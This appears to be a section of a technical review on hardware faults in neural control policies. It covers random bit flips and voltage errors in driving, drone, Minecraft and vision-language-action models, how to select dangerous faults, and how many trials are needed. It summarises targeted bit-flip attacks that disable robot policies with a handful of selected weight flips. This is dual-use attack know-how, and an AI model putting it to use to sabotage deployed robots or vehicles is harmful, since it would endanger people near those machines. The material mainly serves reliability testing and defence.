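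Which bits flip most often also depends on the cause of the fault. In the gate-level study, high-order bits flipped least often. Xie and colleagues simulated arithmetic circuits at reduced voltage and found that high-order bits flipped most often, because they take the longest to compute in a sum and are the first to not finish in time. On one Minecraft task, success rates followed similar trends whether flips were uniform or weighted by this voltage profile. This supports using uniform flips to model voltage errors, but both versions flip bits independently, so the comparison doesn't cover zeroed or striped outputs.

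Tung and colleagues propose an injector that corrupts tensors in software but draws its errors from the gate-level statistics. It divides a tensor into chunks that match the thread groups and decides whether each corruption is a zero, a special value or a set of bit flips. For bit flips, it also draws their number and position. This method keeps most of the speed of a tensor-level test, but it can't produce a crash.

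### Finding the faults that matter

Random injection is a poor way to find rare failures. Jha and colleagues injected 2,400 random faults into GPU instructions while DriveAV was driving. The faults caused silent data corruption that changed the throttle, brake or steering in 1.93% of cases, and made the software crash or hang in 7.35%. None caused a safety hazard, which they defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle or straying more than 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane.

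Testing every fault at every moment wasn't feasible. The list for Apollo had 41 types of fault, such as maximum throttle or a vanished obstacle, and each could occur at any of the 2,400 camera frames in a scenario, giving 98,400 candidates. At nine minutes per simulation, testing them all would take 615 days for one scenario.

DriveFI narrows the list with a Bayesian network, a statistical model that represents which variables influence which others. The selection works as follows:

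1. The simulator runs each scenario without faults and records the system's variables at every frame.
2. The researchers lay out the Bayesian network to match the flow of data through the driving software, over three successive time steps. Each variable follows a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables that feed into it. They fit the weights to healthy runs and to runs with random faults.
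3. For each frame and each candidate fault, the program sets one variable to its faulty value and cuts its links to its normal causes. Variables that the fault can't affect keep their recorded values. The network then predicts the car's most likely speed and heading at the next step.
4. From these, the equations of motion give the stopping distance under emergency braking, $d_{\text{stop}}$. The program subtracts it from the distance to the nearest obstacle or lane boundary, $d_{\text{safe}}$:

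$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

5. The program keeps a fault if $\delta$ is positive without it and zero or negative with it.
6. The full simulator runs the selected faults, one at a time.

In one example, another car moves into the lane and reduces $\delta$ from 20 metres to 2. At that moment, an error that raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 makes a collision unavoidable. The same error a few seconds earlier would have left room to brake.

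The program selected 561 faults across three scenarios, and 460 of them (82%) caused hazards in the full simulation. Picking at random from the full list of candidates would find one of those 460 about once in 640 tries, or once every four days of simulation. Jha and colleagues report a speed-up of 3,690 times, but that counts only the four hours of selection. Simulating the selected faults took another 54 hours, so a fairer figure is about 250 times, measured against the 615 days for a single scenario. Nobody ran the rejected candidates in full, so the number of dangerous faults the method missed is unknown.

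The method relies on named variables such as speed and obstacle distance, which an end-to-end policy doesn't have between its camera and its motors. Researchers can instead rank the policy's weights by their gradients. Searches like these are good at finding dangerous faults, but their failure rates don't measure how often a random fault would be dangerous.

### What to count as failure

Open-loop deviation takes little enough compute to calculate for thousands of faults, which makes it a tempting substitute for robot trials. The raw number is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the policy's typical actions. In *Bit-Flip Attacks*, a deviation of 0.1 is more than half the size of a typical action for the original OpenVLA, but only about an eighth for OpenVLA-OFT.

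Even with a sensible scale, errors on recorded data can be a poor guide to success. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared the two over 930 trials in which a low-cost arm had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. None of the policies had faults, and error was measured as the distance from a human demonstrator's actions. Within each type of policy, those with lower error succeeded more often, but the amount of training data alone could explain this relationship. Across the types trained on the most data, the ranking by error was almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by success. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials.

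That policy usually failed by never moving. This failure doesn't show up in recorded demonstrations, because the demonstrator always moved. The reversal is also partly due to scoring some policies over longer stretches of future actions than others. But SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ were scored over the same stretch and had nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11), while their success rates were 38% and 73%. In trials where the arm started moving, their success rates were 71% and 73%.

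*WorldToken* (2026) reports much better agreement. Across 50 policies in a simulated kitchen, the rank correlation between action error and success was −0.98 (at −1, lower error would always go with higher success). The policies varied widely in model size and amount of training data, and the researchers caution that the correlation doesn't mean action error can rank policies of similar quality. Open-loop error is probably good enough to separate severe from slight damage, but much less reliable for choosing between two layers with similar scores.

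A low deviation can be a bad sign. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) tested policies with wrong readings of the arm's position. The policy that looked most robust on recorded data was the most fragile in closed loop. These errors were in the input, but internal faults could cause a similar problem, because a policy that reacts less to everything also corrects itself less.

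The success rate avoids these problems but records only whether each trial succeeded, so researchers add other measures. The number of steps to completion can show that a damaged robot wanders before succeeding. Xie and colleagues average the steps over successful trials only. This average can improve if damage turns the slowest successes into failures, so it should be read alongside the success rate. Fault studies in driving simulators count traffic violations or measure safety margins. When DriveFI corrupted random outputs of Apollo for 10 to 100 frames, no run counted as a hazard, but the largest departure from the lane centre rose from 0.34 to 0.70 metres, against a limit of 0.80. A count of hazards alone would not have shown how close the car came to the limit.

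### Controls

The basic control is the unperturbed policy, run on the same tasks from the same starting positions. In *Bit-Flip Attacks*, the unperturbed $\pi_0$ scored between 57% and 70%, depending on which small set of episodes a test used. A baseline from another test could therefore create or hide an effect of up to 13 percentage points. Matching the starting positions also lets the experimenter compare trials in pairs. *APEX* (2026), which studies how accurately robots carry out their policies' commands, counts failures that became successes separately from successes that became failures. The difference in success rates alone would hide changes that cancel out.

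A study also needs a control with equally large errors elsewhere to show that the choice of bits matters. *Bit-Flip Attacks* reports a real-robot test in which $\pi_{0.5}$ placed a block in a bowl in 14 of 20 trials with no flips, 16 of 20 with 100 random flips, and 0 of 20 with 100 selected flips. The random flips matched the selected ones only in number. Of the selected flips, 96 hit sign bits and four hit the next-highest bit, so together they changed the stored integers by about 125 on average. Flips spread evenly over all eight bits would change them by about 32. Also, 99 of the selected flips were in the layer that outputs the action, while the random ones were spread over the network.

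The test shows convincingly that the selected flips were worse than random ones. It can't show how much of the difference came from the size of the flips, their layer or the exact weights chosen, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't match layers or bits. Flipping the sign bits of 100 randomly chosen weights in the same output layer would separate the effect of the exact weights from the effects of size and layer. The same study's simulated test of protection has a closer control. Shielding one early layer, with 3.1% of the weights, preserved 24 successes in 30 against a three-flip attack, while shielding a random 3.0% of the weights preserved only 3.

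A sham injection runs every step of the procedure but leaves the layer's values unchanged, so any drop in success comes from the procedure itself. *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026) includes this control. On a drawer task, the policy succeeded in 41 of 64 trials with no injection, 41 of 64 with the sham, and 36 of 64 with one real intervention. The 95% interval for the change under the real intervention runs from a loss of 20 percentage points to a gain of 5, so the test neither establishes an effect nor rules out a large one.

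### How many trials

A success rate from a few trials is a rough estimate. Xie and colleagues repeated one damaged Minecraft task 200 times and reported the rate along the way. The intervals below are exact 95% binomial intervals calculated from their percentages:

| Trials | Measured success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85.0% | 62% to 97% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 82% to 95% |
| 200 | 89.5% | 84% to 93% |

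The claim that 100 repetitions guarantee a confidence interval of 3% to 5% is somewhat optimistic even at 90% success, where the interval extends about six percentage points either side of the measured rate. At 50% success, it extends about ten.

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval contains every true success rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. If a robot never succeeds in $n$ trials, its upper limit is

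$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

The upper limit on the true success rate is 16.8% for the real robot's 0 of 20 and 7.1% for OpenVLA's 0 of 50 in simulation. A robot would have to fail 368 times in a row to bring the limit below 1%. By the same calculation, DriveFI's 2,400 random faults without a hazard are compatible with a true hazard rate of up to 0.15%.

Small samples make comparisons even harder. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of one policy that succeeds in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another that succeeds in 11 of 17 (65%). There is still an 11% chance that the second policy is better.

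*CORE-RL* (2026) explains that the exact interval keeps its guarantee for any number of trials, but only if they are independent and have the same chance of failure. Robot experiments easily break these conditions. Pooling several tasks mixes different chances of success, as *Memory Without Curation* (2026) notes, and repeating a deterministic policy from the same simulated start gives the same result every time. In fault experiments, running 50 trials with one set of flips gives little information about random flips in general, even though it measures the effect of that set well. Using a new random set for every trial avoids this problem.

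### A test of one policy, layer by layer

Suppose an engineer wants to know which part of OpenVLA-OFT is most sensitive to random memory errors when its weights are stored in INT8. This policy suits the test because its regression head does not start from random noise, so error-free runs from the same starting state should give the same result.

The engineer divides the network into 36 parts: two vision encoders, the projector, 32 transformer blocks and the action head. *SEAR* (2026) takes its trials from LIBERO-Spatial, where each of the ten tasks has 50 fixed starting states. Every condition uses the same 200 trials, with 20 starting states from each task. Each trial gets its own random set of flips, which stays in memory for the whole run.

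| Condition | Trials |
|---|---|
| Pilot: five numbers of flips across the whole network, 50 trials each | 250 |
| Healthy network | 200 |
| Sham injection | 200 |
| Flips spread over the whole network | 200 |
| The same number of flips in each of the 36 parts | 7,200 |
| The four parts outside the transformer blocks, at the blocks' bit error rate | 800 |
| Total | 8,850 |

The engineer uses the pilot run to choose the number of flips. With too few, every part scores about 97%, and with too many, every part scores zero. The engineer might try 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 flips, and choose the number at which about half the trials fail. The 32 blocks are the same size, so an equal number of flips also gives them an equal error rate, and only the other four parts need a second run.

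The analysis compares each damaged trial with the healthy trial from the same start. With 41 comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so each p-value must be below 0.05/41, or about 0.0012. If the damage only turns successes into failures, 11 lost trials out of 200 are enough, because the probability that 11 coin tosses all land the same way is about 0.001. A part whose faults cause 8% of trials to fail would reach that count about nine times in ten. A part that loses no trials could still have a true loss rate as high as 1.8%.

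For every set of flips, the engineer also records the open-loop deviation on a few hundred stored images, the number of steps to completion and the kind of failure, such as an arm that never moves or a gripper that opens too soon. The engineer can then check whether deviation predicts failure in this damaged policy. If it does, the next study can use deviation to screen layers. At half a minute per trial, the test would take about three days on one GPU.

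Brief processor errors need a separate test that corrupts activations instead of weights and uses the gate-level statistics instead of single bit flips. Because the timing of these errors also matters, they would be injected separately during the reach, the grasp and the release, which would triple the 8,000 single-part trials to 24,000. Testing only the three most sensitive and two least sensitive parts would reduce the number to 3,000.

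## Random hardware faults in driving, drone and manipulation policies

Most experiments with random internal faults use driving simulators, simulated drones or a video game, and very few involve a robot arm. Differences in the size and duration of the errors explain much of the apparent conflict between their results. For example, one driving network kept driving normally after two of its weight bits flipped, while another usually crashed the car when a single neuron took a wrong value. A language-model planner failed when about one in two million of its intermediate results was wrong.

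### Driving networks

In *AVFI*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) described an early tool for injecting faults into self-driving systems. They used it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a convolutional network trained by imitation to drive from front-camera images. The tool can target particular neurons and layers and add noise to the network's weights. It can also flip bits in the car's simulated hardware or hold them at one value. However, the published results cover only faulty sensor inputs and delayed commands, so they don't show how damage to a layer affects the car's driving.

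The delay test is still somewhat relevant to internal faults, because a fault that hangs or crashes the program also delays its commands. Jha and colleagues found that traffic violations per kilometre rose significantly as the delay between the network's output and the car's controls grew. One of their delays was 30 frames, or two seconds in their simulator.

In *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) injected faults into the layers of a driving agent called Learning by Cheating. The agent takes a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and outputs a few points for the car to drive through. A conventional controller converts these points into steering, throttle and braking. A run counted as a success if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

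The researchers used PyTorchFI, an open-source tool that overwrites chosen numbers in a running network. At every step of the simulation, they replaced one weight, one neuron's output, or one neuron's output in every convolutional layer with a random value from a fixed range. Each row below adds up 20 runs, five on each of four routes:

| Fault | Range of values | Successes | Collisions | Red lights ignored |
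|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | ±1,000 | 16 | 3 | 3 of 73 |
| One weight | ±10,000 | 16 | 4 | 4 of 72 |
| One neuron | ±1,000 | 4 | 16 | 10 of 37 |
| One neuron | ±10,000 | 0 | 20 | 6 of 10 |
| One neuron per layer | ±50 | 5 | 14 | 21 of 36 |
| One neuron per layer | ±100 | 0 | 20 | 15 of 22 |

Faults in one neuron per layer did the most harm for their magnitude. At ±100, they made every run end in a collision, while a fault in a single neuron did so only at ±10,000. Faults in a single weight did the least harm.

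The injected values are extreme; PyTorchFI's default range is only −1 to 1. The agent's code uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which a single bit flip can hardly turn an ordinary weight into a number in the hundreds or thousands. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight smaller than 2 multiplies it by about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ or makes it infinite or undefined, and flipping any other bit leaves it smaller than 2. Activations can be larger to begin with, and flipping one particular bit of the 32 turns an activation of 3 into 768.

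A bit flip could produce these values more easily in a float16 network, where flipping the top exponent bit can turn 0.005 into about 328. The CARLA experiments therefore resemble the worst single-bit fault in a float16 network, repeated for every image. Piazzesi and colleagues describe their faults as software faults, and a software bug could write any value. But the collision rates are weak evidence of how often a stray particle would make the car crash.

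Wrong weights had surprisingly little effect. A convolutional layer applies each weight at every position in the image, so one wrong weight can change an entire output map. Piazzesi and colleagues suggest that the effect was small because the network has a huge number of weights and doesn't use all of them for a given input. Their way of choosing weights may also have contributed. PyTorchFI's function for picking a random weight didn't work with their setup, so they wrote a replacement that chose only among the first 61 filters of a layer. Increasing the range tenfold left the number of successes at 16, as one would expect if many of the altered weights had no influence on the output.

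The car completed 96 of the 120 fault-free runs, but these runs aren't a proper baseline because the results list them under different routes from the faulted runs. Comparisons between the fault types are more reliable, since every row of the table covers the same four routes. Sixteen successes against four is a clear difference even with 20 runs each, although 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate from 56% to 94%.

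Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested much milder faults on Supercombo, a network used in real cars as part of the driver-assistance system openpilot. Supercombo combines camera, radar and GPS data to estimate the lanes, the motion of the car ahead and the path to follow. Separate planners then work out the acceleration and steering.

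The study was mainly a search for dangerous bits, with random flips included for comparison. In CARLA, the car cruised at 35 miles an hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle, and then met a curve, a slowing or stopping car, or a car that cut in. During the drive, the researchers flipped the sign bits of two randomly chosen weights. They flipped two because common error-correcting memory can repair one wrong bit in a stored word but can detect two without being able to repair them.

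The random flips caused no accidents. The car followed too closely in 0.5% of drives with flips and in none without them. It left its lane in 1% of drives in both cases. Triggering the flips at a dangerous moment, such as when the car was closing in on the one ahead, gave the same percentages as triggering them at a random time.

A flipped sign bit is a fairly mild fault in a floating-point network because it changes a weight by only twice its magnitude, and two wrong weights among millions are very few. The result suggests that a rare memory error of moderate size will seldom cause an accident, but it doesn't cover flips in exponent bits.

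Jha and colleagues also found no hazards when they used DriveFI to inject 2,400 random faults into a modular driving system. They attribute this partly to the system's overlapping sensors, since correct data from one sensor can make up for an error in processing data from another. A policy that relies on a single camera lacks this protection.

### Learned navigation

*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) compares several kinds of fault on two simulated tasks. In the simpler one, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps. In the other, a drone flies through a building for as long as it can without hitting anything.

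Both agents learned by reinforcement learning, improving through trial and error instead of copying demonstrations. They estimate how much future reward each possible action will bring and use these estimates to choose an action. The drone's policy is a small end-to-end network with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, which turn the image from its front camera into scores for 25 actions.

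A fault during training can damage what the agent has learned, but further training can repair it. When Wan and colleagues flipped bits during a single training episode of the grid task, early faults at low error rates barely changed the final success rate. Higher error rates did more harm. Later faults did too, presumably because the agent had less training left in which to recover.

The researchers compared the neural network with a lookup table that stores a separate value for each cell and action. A fault quickly wiped out much of what either had learned, but the network relearned it faster. After bit flips in the 900th episode, both could get back above 95% success, but the table needed about twice as many episodes.

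When permanent faults were present during training, bits stuck at 0 had a negligible effect on the network up to a rate of 0.7%, while bits stuck at 1 noticeably damaged its training at only 0.2%. This is partly because about 88% of the bits in the network's weights would have been 0 anyway, so sticking them at 0 changed nothing. Sticking 0.7% of bits at 0 therefore changed only about 0.09% of them, while sticking 0.2% at 1 changed about 0.18%, roughly twice as many.

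The size of the errors probably also mattered. Wan and colleagues point out that most of the weights were close to zero, so a high-order bit stuck at 1 turned a small weight into a large one. Once the rate of permanent faults passed a threshold, another 1,000 episodes of training brought no obvious improvement. In the lookup table, bits stuck at 0 and bits stuck at 1 did similar damage, and the agent could often learn a route that avoided a cell with a wrong value.

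The drone experiments showed the same pattern. The network was trained offline, and its last two layers continued training during flight. At a bit error rate of one in a thousand, bits stuck at 1 severely shortened the drone's flights, and bits stuck at 0 had a moderate effect. These results apply to robots that keep learning on their own hardware, whereas a policy trained fully before deployment is exposed to the robot's hardware faults only during use.

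During use on the grid, flips that affected a single step had a negligible effect on success compared with flips that stayed in memory for the whole run, because the agent could make up for one bad move.

In the drone's network, brief errors in the input image did relatively little harm because they affected only one frame and neighbouring pixels contain much the same information. Brief activation errors shortened flights more, and errors in the weights shortened them more still. Permanent activation faults had severe effects because they corrupted every decision of the flight.

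Wan and colleagues rank weight faults as more harmful than activation faults only when the activation errors are brief. This helps explain why neuron faults looked much worse than weight faults in the CARLA results. Piazzesi and colleagues repeated their neuron faults at every step, so those faults resemble the permanent activation faults in the drone.

When errors were injected into one layer of the drone's network at a time, the first two convolutional layers were the most tolerant, and the final layer, which outputs the action scores, was the most vulnerable. That layer has only 25 outputs, so at the same bit error rate it probably received far fewer errors than the large layer before it.

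Wan and colleagues attribute the tolerance of the early layers to the two operations that follow them. One replaces negative values with zero, and the other, max-pooling, keeps only the largest value in each small area of the image. Both can remove a value that an error has made too low, but max-pooling passes on a value that an error has made too high. Standard transformer blocks have no max-pooling, so the tolerance of the drone's early layers may not carry over to VLA models.

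The number format also made a difference. The researchers ran the drone's policy in three 16-bit fixed-point formats, which divide the bits differently between the whole-number part and the fraction:

| Sign, integer and fraction bits | Value of the top integer bit | Smallest step |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 11 | 8 | 0.0005 |
| 1, 7, 8 | 64 | 0.004 |
| 1, 10, 5 | 512 | 0.03 |

The drone flew equally well with all three formats when there were no errors, but the first format was consistently the most resilient. Its range was just wide enough for the network's weights. The third format's range is wider than necessary, and flipping its top integer bit changes a weight by 64 times as much as in the first. An engineer can therefore reduce the damage from high-order flips by choosing the format with the narrowest range that holds the weights.

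### A planner and a controller in Minecraft

The drone's network is tiny compared with a VLA model. In *CREATE*, Xie and colleagues injected errors into a much larger system, the Minecraft agent JARVIS-1. JARVIS-1 has two networks, a planner and a controller. The planner, a language model, breaks a task such as making a stone pickaxe into subtasks such as mining logs. The controller chooses the agent's next action based on the game screen and the current subtask. The controller by itself is an end-to-end policy, although its actions go to a game rather than to motors.

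Both networks ran in INT8. The researchers flipped random bits in the results of the matrix multiplications to imitate a processor running at too low a voltage. They assumed that error-correcting memory would keep the stored weights intact, so all the errors were transient. They injected errors into one network at a time and repeated each experiment at least 100 times.

| | Planner | Controller |
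|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7.9 billion | 61 million |
| Multiplications per call | 5.3 trillion | 0.1 trillion |
| When it runs | Once per plan | At every step |
| Bit error rate at which success drops | about 2 × 10⁻⁸ | about 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Wrong results at that rate | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 400 |

The last row follows from the study's hardware, which stores each result in 24 bits. The controller tolerated a bit error rate about 5,000 times as high as the planner did. The controller still worked well at a rate of 10⁻⁵, but the same rate in the planner kept the agent from completing either of the two main test tasks. Around each threshold, the average number of steps rose as the success rate fell, so even the successful runs took longer.

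When the researchers simulated both networks at 0.75 volts instead of the normal 0.9, without any protection against such errors, the success rate fell to nearly zero on all eight tasks tested. Power scales with the square of the voltage, so this reduction would cut power by about 30% if the agent still worked.

Xie and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The first is how often each network runs. The controller can correct a bad action at the next step, but if the planner outputs a wrong subtask, the controller may follow it for hundreds of steps. The agent replans only if a subtask is still incomplete after 600 steps, and the run fails after 12,000.

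This is plausible, but no experiment in the study isolates it, for example by running the planner more often. One controller call takes about a fiftieth as many multiplications as one planner call, but 1,000 controller steps take about 19 times as many. At the same bit error rate, the controller is therefore likely to have more errors during a task, so the gap certainly isn't due to the controller doing less arithmetic.

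The second explanation is a normalization problem that also appeared in the team's earlier work on language models. A large error distorts the statistics used to rescale the whole vector. In one example from the planner, an error moved the mean from 5.36 to 9.93. The controller's activations lack the planner's few very large values, and in its example the standard deviation moved only from 7.05 to 7.21. The two examples aren't directly comparable, since one gives a mean and the other a standard deviation.

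Injecting errors into one component at a time gives better evidence. In the planner, the last layer of attention and the last layer of the MLP, which both feed into a normalization, were noticeably more sensitive than layers that don't, such as the one that computes the attention keys. The controller's components differed only slightly. How often a network runs can't explain the differences within the planner, because these layers run equally often. Spreading the unusually large values across the vector, in a way that leaves the error-free output unchanged, also made the planner more tolerant of errors. Large activations before normalization therefore explain at least part of the gap between the planner and the controller, but the study doesn't show how much of the gap is due to how often each network runs.

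The controller's performance at mining logs and stone dropped abruptly once the bit error rate passed 10⁻⁴, while its performance at hunting chickens and collecting wool declined gradually. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the subtasks, since one misplaced blow can interrupt the mining of a block, whereas animals move unpredictably, so the agent has to keep adjusting anyway.

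The same contrast appears within a single subtask, where errors did more harm while the agent was chopping a tree than while it was searching for one. Xie and colleagues link this to the controller's scores for the possible actions. The scores are nearly equal during the search, because many directions are about equally good, but one action scores far above the rest during chopping.

A clear lead in the scores should make a choice harder to overturn, which complicates this explanation. When scores are nearly equal, a small error can change the winner, but the new winner is probably just as good. Changing the choice during chopping takes a larger error, but the agent then does something useless. So the scores indicate how harmful a wrong choice would be, not how likely it is.

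Mistakes are also easier to recover from in Minecraft than in physical manipulation. An agent that misses a tree loses time but can try again, with up to 12,000 steps to complete the task, whereas a robot arm may break what it is handling. The controller's threshold of 10⁻⁴ should therefore not serve as an estimate for a policy that controls a physical arm.

### Vision encoders and VLA models

Both vision encoders in OpenVLA are vision transformers, and researchers have used radiation to study hardware faults in such networks. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* covers 12 vision transformers on two NVIDIA GPU architectures, combining more than 70 hours of neutron-beam experiments with more than 600 hours of software fault simulation. The beam experiments provide physical evidence that simulation alone can't, because neutrons hit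 the whole chip, while simulation alters only the values an experimenter chooses.

These tests involve vision models by themselves, so they can't show whether a robot would complete its task. If an error slightly shifts the features that represent an object's position, a classifier can still name the object correctly, but a robot could fail to grasp it. Conversely, a robot that takes a new image several times a second can recover from a brief error that would make a classifier give the wrong answer.

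Few studies examine random internal faults in complete VLA models. Much of the recent work on "faults" in these models concerns other parts of the robot, while the network itself computes correctly. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests errors in camera placement, calibration and motion, and *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) studies faulty joints.

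Xie and colleagues simulated voltage errors in OpenVLA and three other robot policies, RoboFlamingo, Octo and RT-1. They report only how much energy the processor could save while their protections kept task performance at its normal level, not how quickly an unprotected OpenVLA's success rate falls as the error rate rises. The average saving in computing energy was 50.7% for OpenVLA and RoboFlamingo, which they treated as planners, and 39.3% for Octo and RT-1, which they treated as controllers.

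The two explanations for the Minecraft results lead to opposite predictions for OpenVLA, so those results don't settle the question. Like the controller, OpenVLA processes a new image for every action and can correct itself. But it also depends on a language model with billions of weights, as the planner does, and that model, Llama 2, has the same weakness around normalization. OpenVLA also performs about 4.6 trillion multiplications per action, nearly as many as the planner performs for a whole Minecraft plan, so at the same bit error rate, a single arm movement would involve almost as many errors.

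If the planner was fragile mainly because it ran so rarely, OpenVLA should tolerate far more errors. If the main cause was the large activations, many of OpenVLA's actions could already be wrong at an error rate near 2 × 10⁻⁸. Policies that output several actions at a time fall between OpenVLA and the planner. For example, $\pi_0$ executes up to 25 actions before it processes a new image, so it has fewer chances to correct itself than OpenVLA but many more than the planner.

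*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that flipping 300 random bits in OpenVLA's INT8 weights left its success rate close to normal. This is a very low bit error rate, about 5 × 10⁻⁹ if all of the model's roughly 7.5 billion weights are in INT8, and a quarter of the rate at which the Minecraft planner began to fail.

Even at equal rates, the two kinds of error would differ in size. In INT8 arithmetic, flipping one bit of a weight changes a single product, and therefore the sum, by at most 128 × 128 = 16,384 units. Flipping the top bit of the 24-bit sum changes it by more than eight million. However, an error in a sum is transient, while a wrong weight persists.

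## Worst-case weight errors: how few bits are enough

Tests with random errors show what a policy usually survives. To look for the worst case, researchers estimate how much harm flipping each stored bit could do, flip the highest-ranked bits, and run the robot. Some VLA models with tens of billions of bits stop succeeding after one to five of these flips, and others after a few hundred. Each count is an upper limit on the number of flips needed, because a better search might find a smaller set.

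### Why random errors miss the weights that matter

To a first approximation, a set of flips changes one component of the robot's action by

$$\delta a \approx \sum_i g_i\,\Delta w_i,$$

where $\Delta w_i$ is the change in weight $i$ and $g_i$ is the action's gradient for that weight. The sum is large if the changes are large, if they hit weights with steep gradients, and if their effects all push the same way.

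In an INT8 network, the size of the change explains little of the gap between random and selected flips. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derived the expected squared error that random flips cause in a neuron's output. For $B$-bit integer weights, inputs $x$ and a small bit error rate $p$, it is approximately

$$E[(y'-y)^2] \approx p\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}\,\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

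Flipping a random bit in an eight-bit weight changes the weight by a root-mean-square of 52 integer steps. The largest possible change is 128 steps, so flipping the worst bit instead of a random one makes the change only about 2.5 times larger.

The signs of the effects matter more. Random flips push the action in different directions and partly cancel, so 300 of them typically have about 17 times the effect of one. If all 300 push the same way, they have about 300 times the effect.

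Sensitivity also varies greatly between weights. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipped sign bits in 48 image classifiers. In many of them, even 100,000 random flips didn't consistently lower accuracy, but two selected flips removed 99.8% of the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. A weight's position could matter more than its size. In the classifier ShuffleNetV2, one flip chosen by weight size removed 0.13% of the accuracy when chosen from the whole network, and 93.9% when chosen from the first ten layers.

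Galil and colleagues explain the unevenness with a second-order approximation. Training ends near a minimum of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), where the loss has almost no slope. Flipping the sign of a floating-point weight $\theta$ changes it by $-2\theta$, which raises the loss by about

$$\Delta R \approx 2\,\theta^2 H.$$

Here $H$ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends upwards as that weight changes. A flip does little harm if the weight is small or if the loss stays nearly flat as the weight changes.

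This formula doesn't carry over directly to INT8, where flipping the sign bit moves a weight by 128 steps whatever its value. Flipping it in a large weight therefore does no more harm than in a small one in the same row, unless the large weight has a larger gradient. This may be why, in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, 100 flips chosen by weight size changed OpenVLA-OFT's action by only about 0.004, or half a percent of its normal size. 300 random flips had a similarly small effect.

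VLA models contain language models, and some language models depend heavily on a few weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a handful of weights in OLMo-7B to zero. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 9.6 to 42,024. Its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so how severe the damage appears can depend on the measure used.

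In the smaller OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples, which suggests that the critical weights are much the same for every input. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed weights chosen by size alone and found no measurable effect. Those models may have no critical weights, or selecting by size may have missed them.

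If 1,000 of OpenVLA's roughly 7.5 billion weights were critical (the true number is unknown), 300 random flips would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of hitting at least one. Random tests are too small to show how rare such weights are. Five random sets of 300 flips left OpenVLA working, but that result is still compatible with up to 0.25% of its bits (about 150 million) each being enough to break it on its own.

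An experiment with $\pi_{0.5}$ separates the effect of a weight change's direction from that of its size. Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, edited the policy's weights to correct a misread instruction, which raised its successes from 27 to 106 in 128 simulated trials. A random change of the same size in the same layers had no detectable effect, with 9 successes in 64 trials against 13 for the unedited policy. Unlike a harmful bit flip, the corrective edit changed many weights slightly and improved the policy. But the experiment included a control matched in size and location, which the bit-flip experiments on robots lack.

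### Flip counts for VLA models

The search in *Bit-Flip Attacks* estimates how far each flip would push the action in one chosen direction, then selects the bits with the largest estimates. All the errors are logical faults, meaning that the researchers changed stored INT8 numbers in software and left the scales and activations intact. These are the closed-loop success rates on LIBERO:

| Policy and suite | Trials | No flips | Selected flips | Random flips |
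|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 50 | 88% | 0% with 3 | 80% with 300 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 30 | 80% | 0% with 5 | not reported |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 30 | 83% | 0% with 2 | not reported |
| OpenVLA, Long | 30 | 50% | 0% with 1 | not reported |
| $\pi_0$, Spatial | 30 | 70% | 0% with about 100 | about the same as no flips, with 300 |
| $\pi_0$, Object | 30 | 87% | 3% with 100 | 70% with 100 |
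| $\pi_{0.5}$, Spatial | 30 | 93% | 30% with 100, 0% with 300 | 97% with 300 |

OpenVLA-OFT, which has a direct regression head, was at least as fragile as the original OpenVLA. One selected bit flip in its action head made it fail in closed loop. In open loop, three flips moved its action by 0.828, slightly more than the action's normal size. Flipping 100 bits moved it by 1.13, so most of the damage came from the first few.

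The researchers suggest that one bit flip was enough on LIBERO-Long because its tasks last longest, which gives errors more time to accumulate. That is plausible, but the policy succeeded only half the time on this suite before any bits were flipped, so it also had less performance to lose.

These counts give only approximate success rates. With no successes in 30 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 11.6%. In a second test of $\pi_0$ on LIBERO-Spatial, 100 flips selected to push all the action values upwards left 2 successes in 30 trials instead of none. Flips selected to push them all downwards left 8, and flips selected for three random directions left 2, 2 and 4, while the healthy policy succeeded 18 times. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular direction, although some directions do more harm than others.

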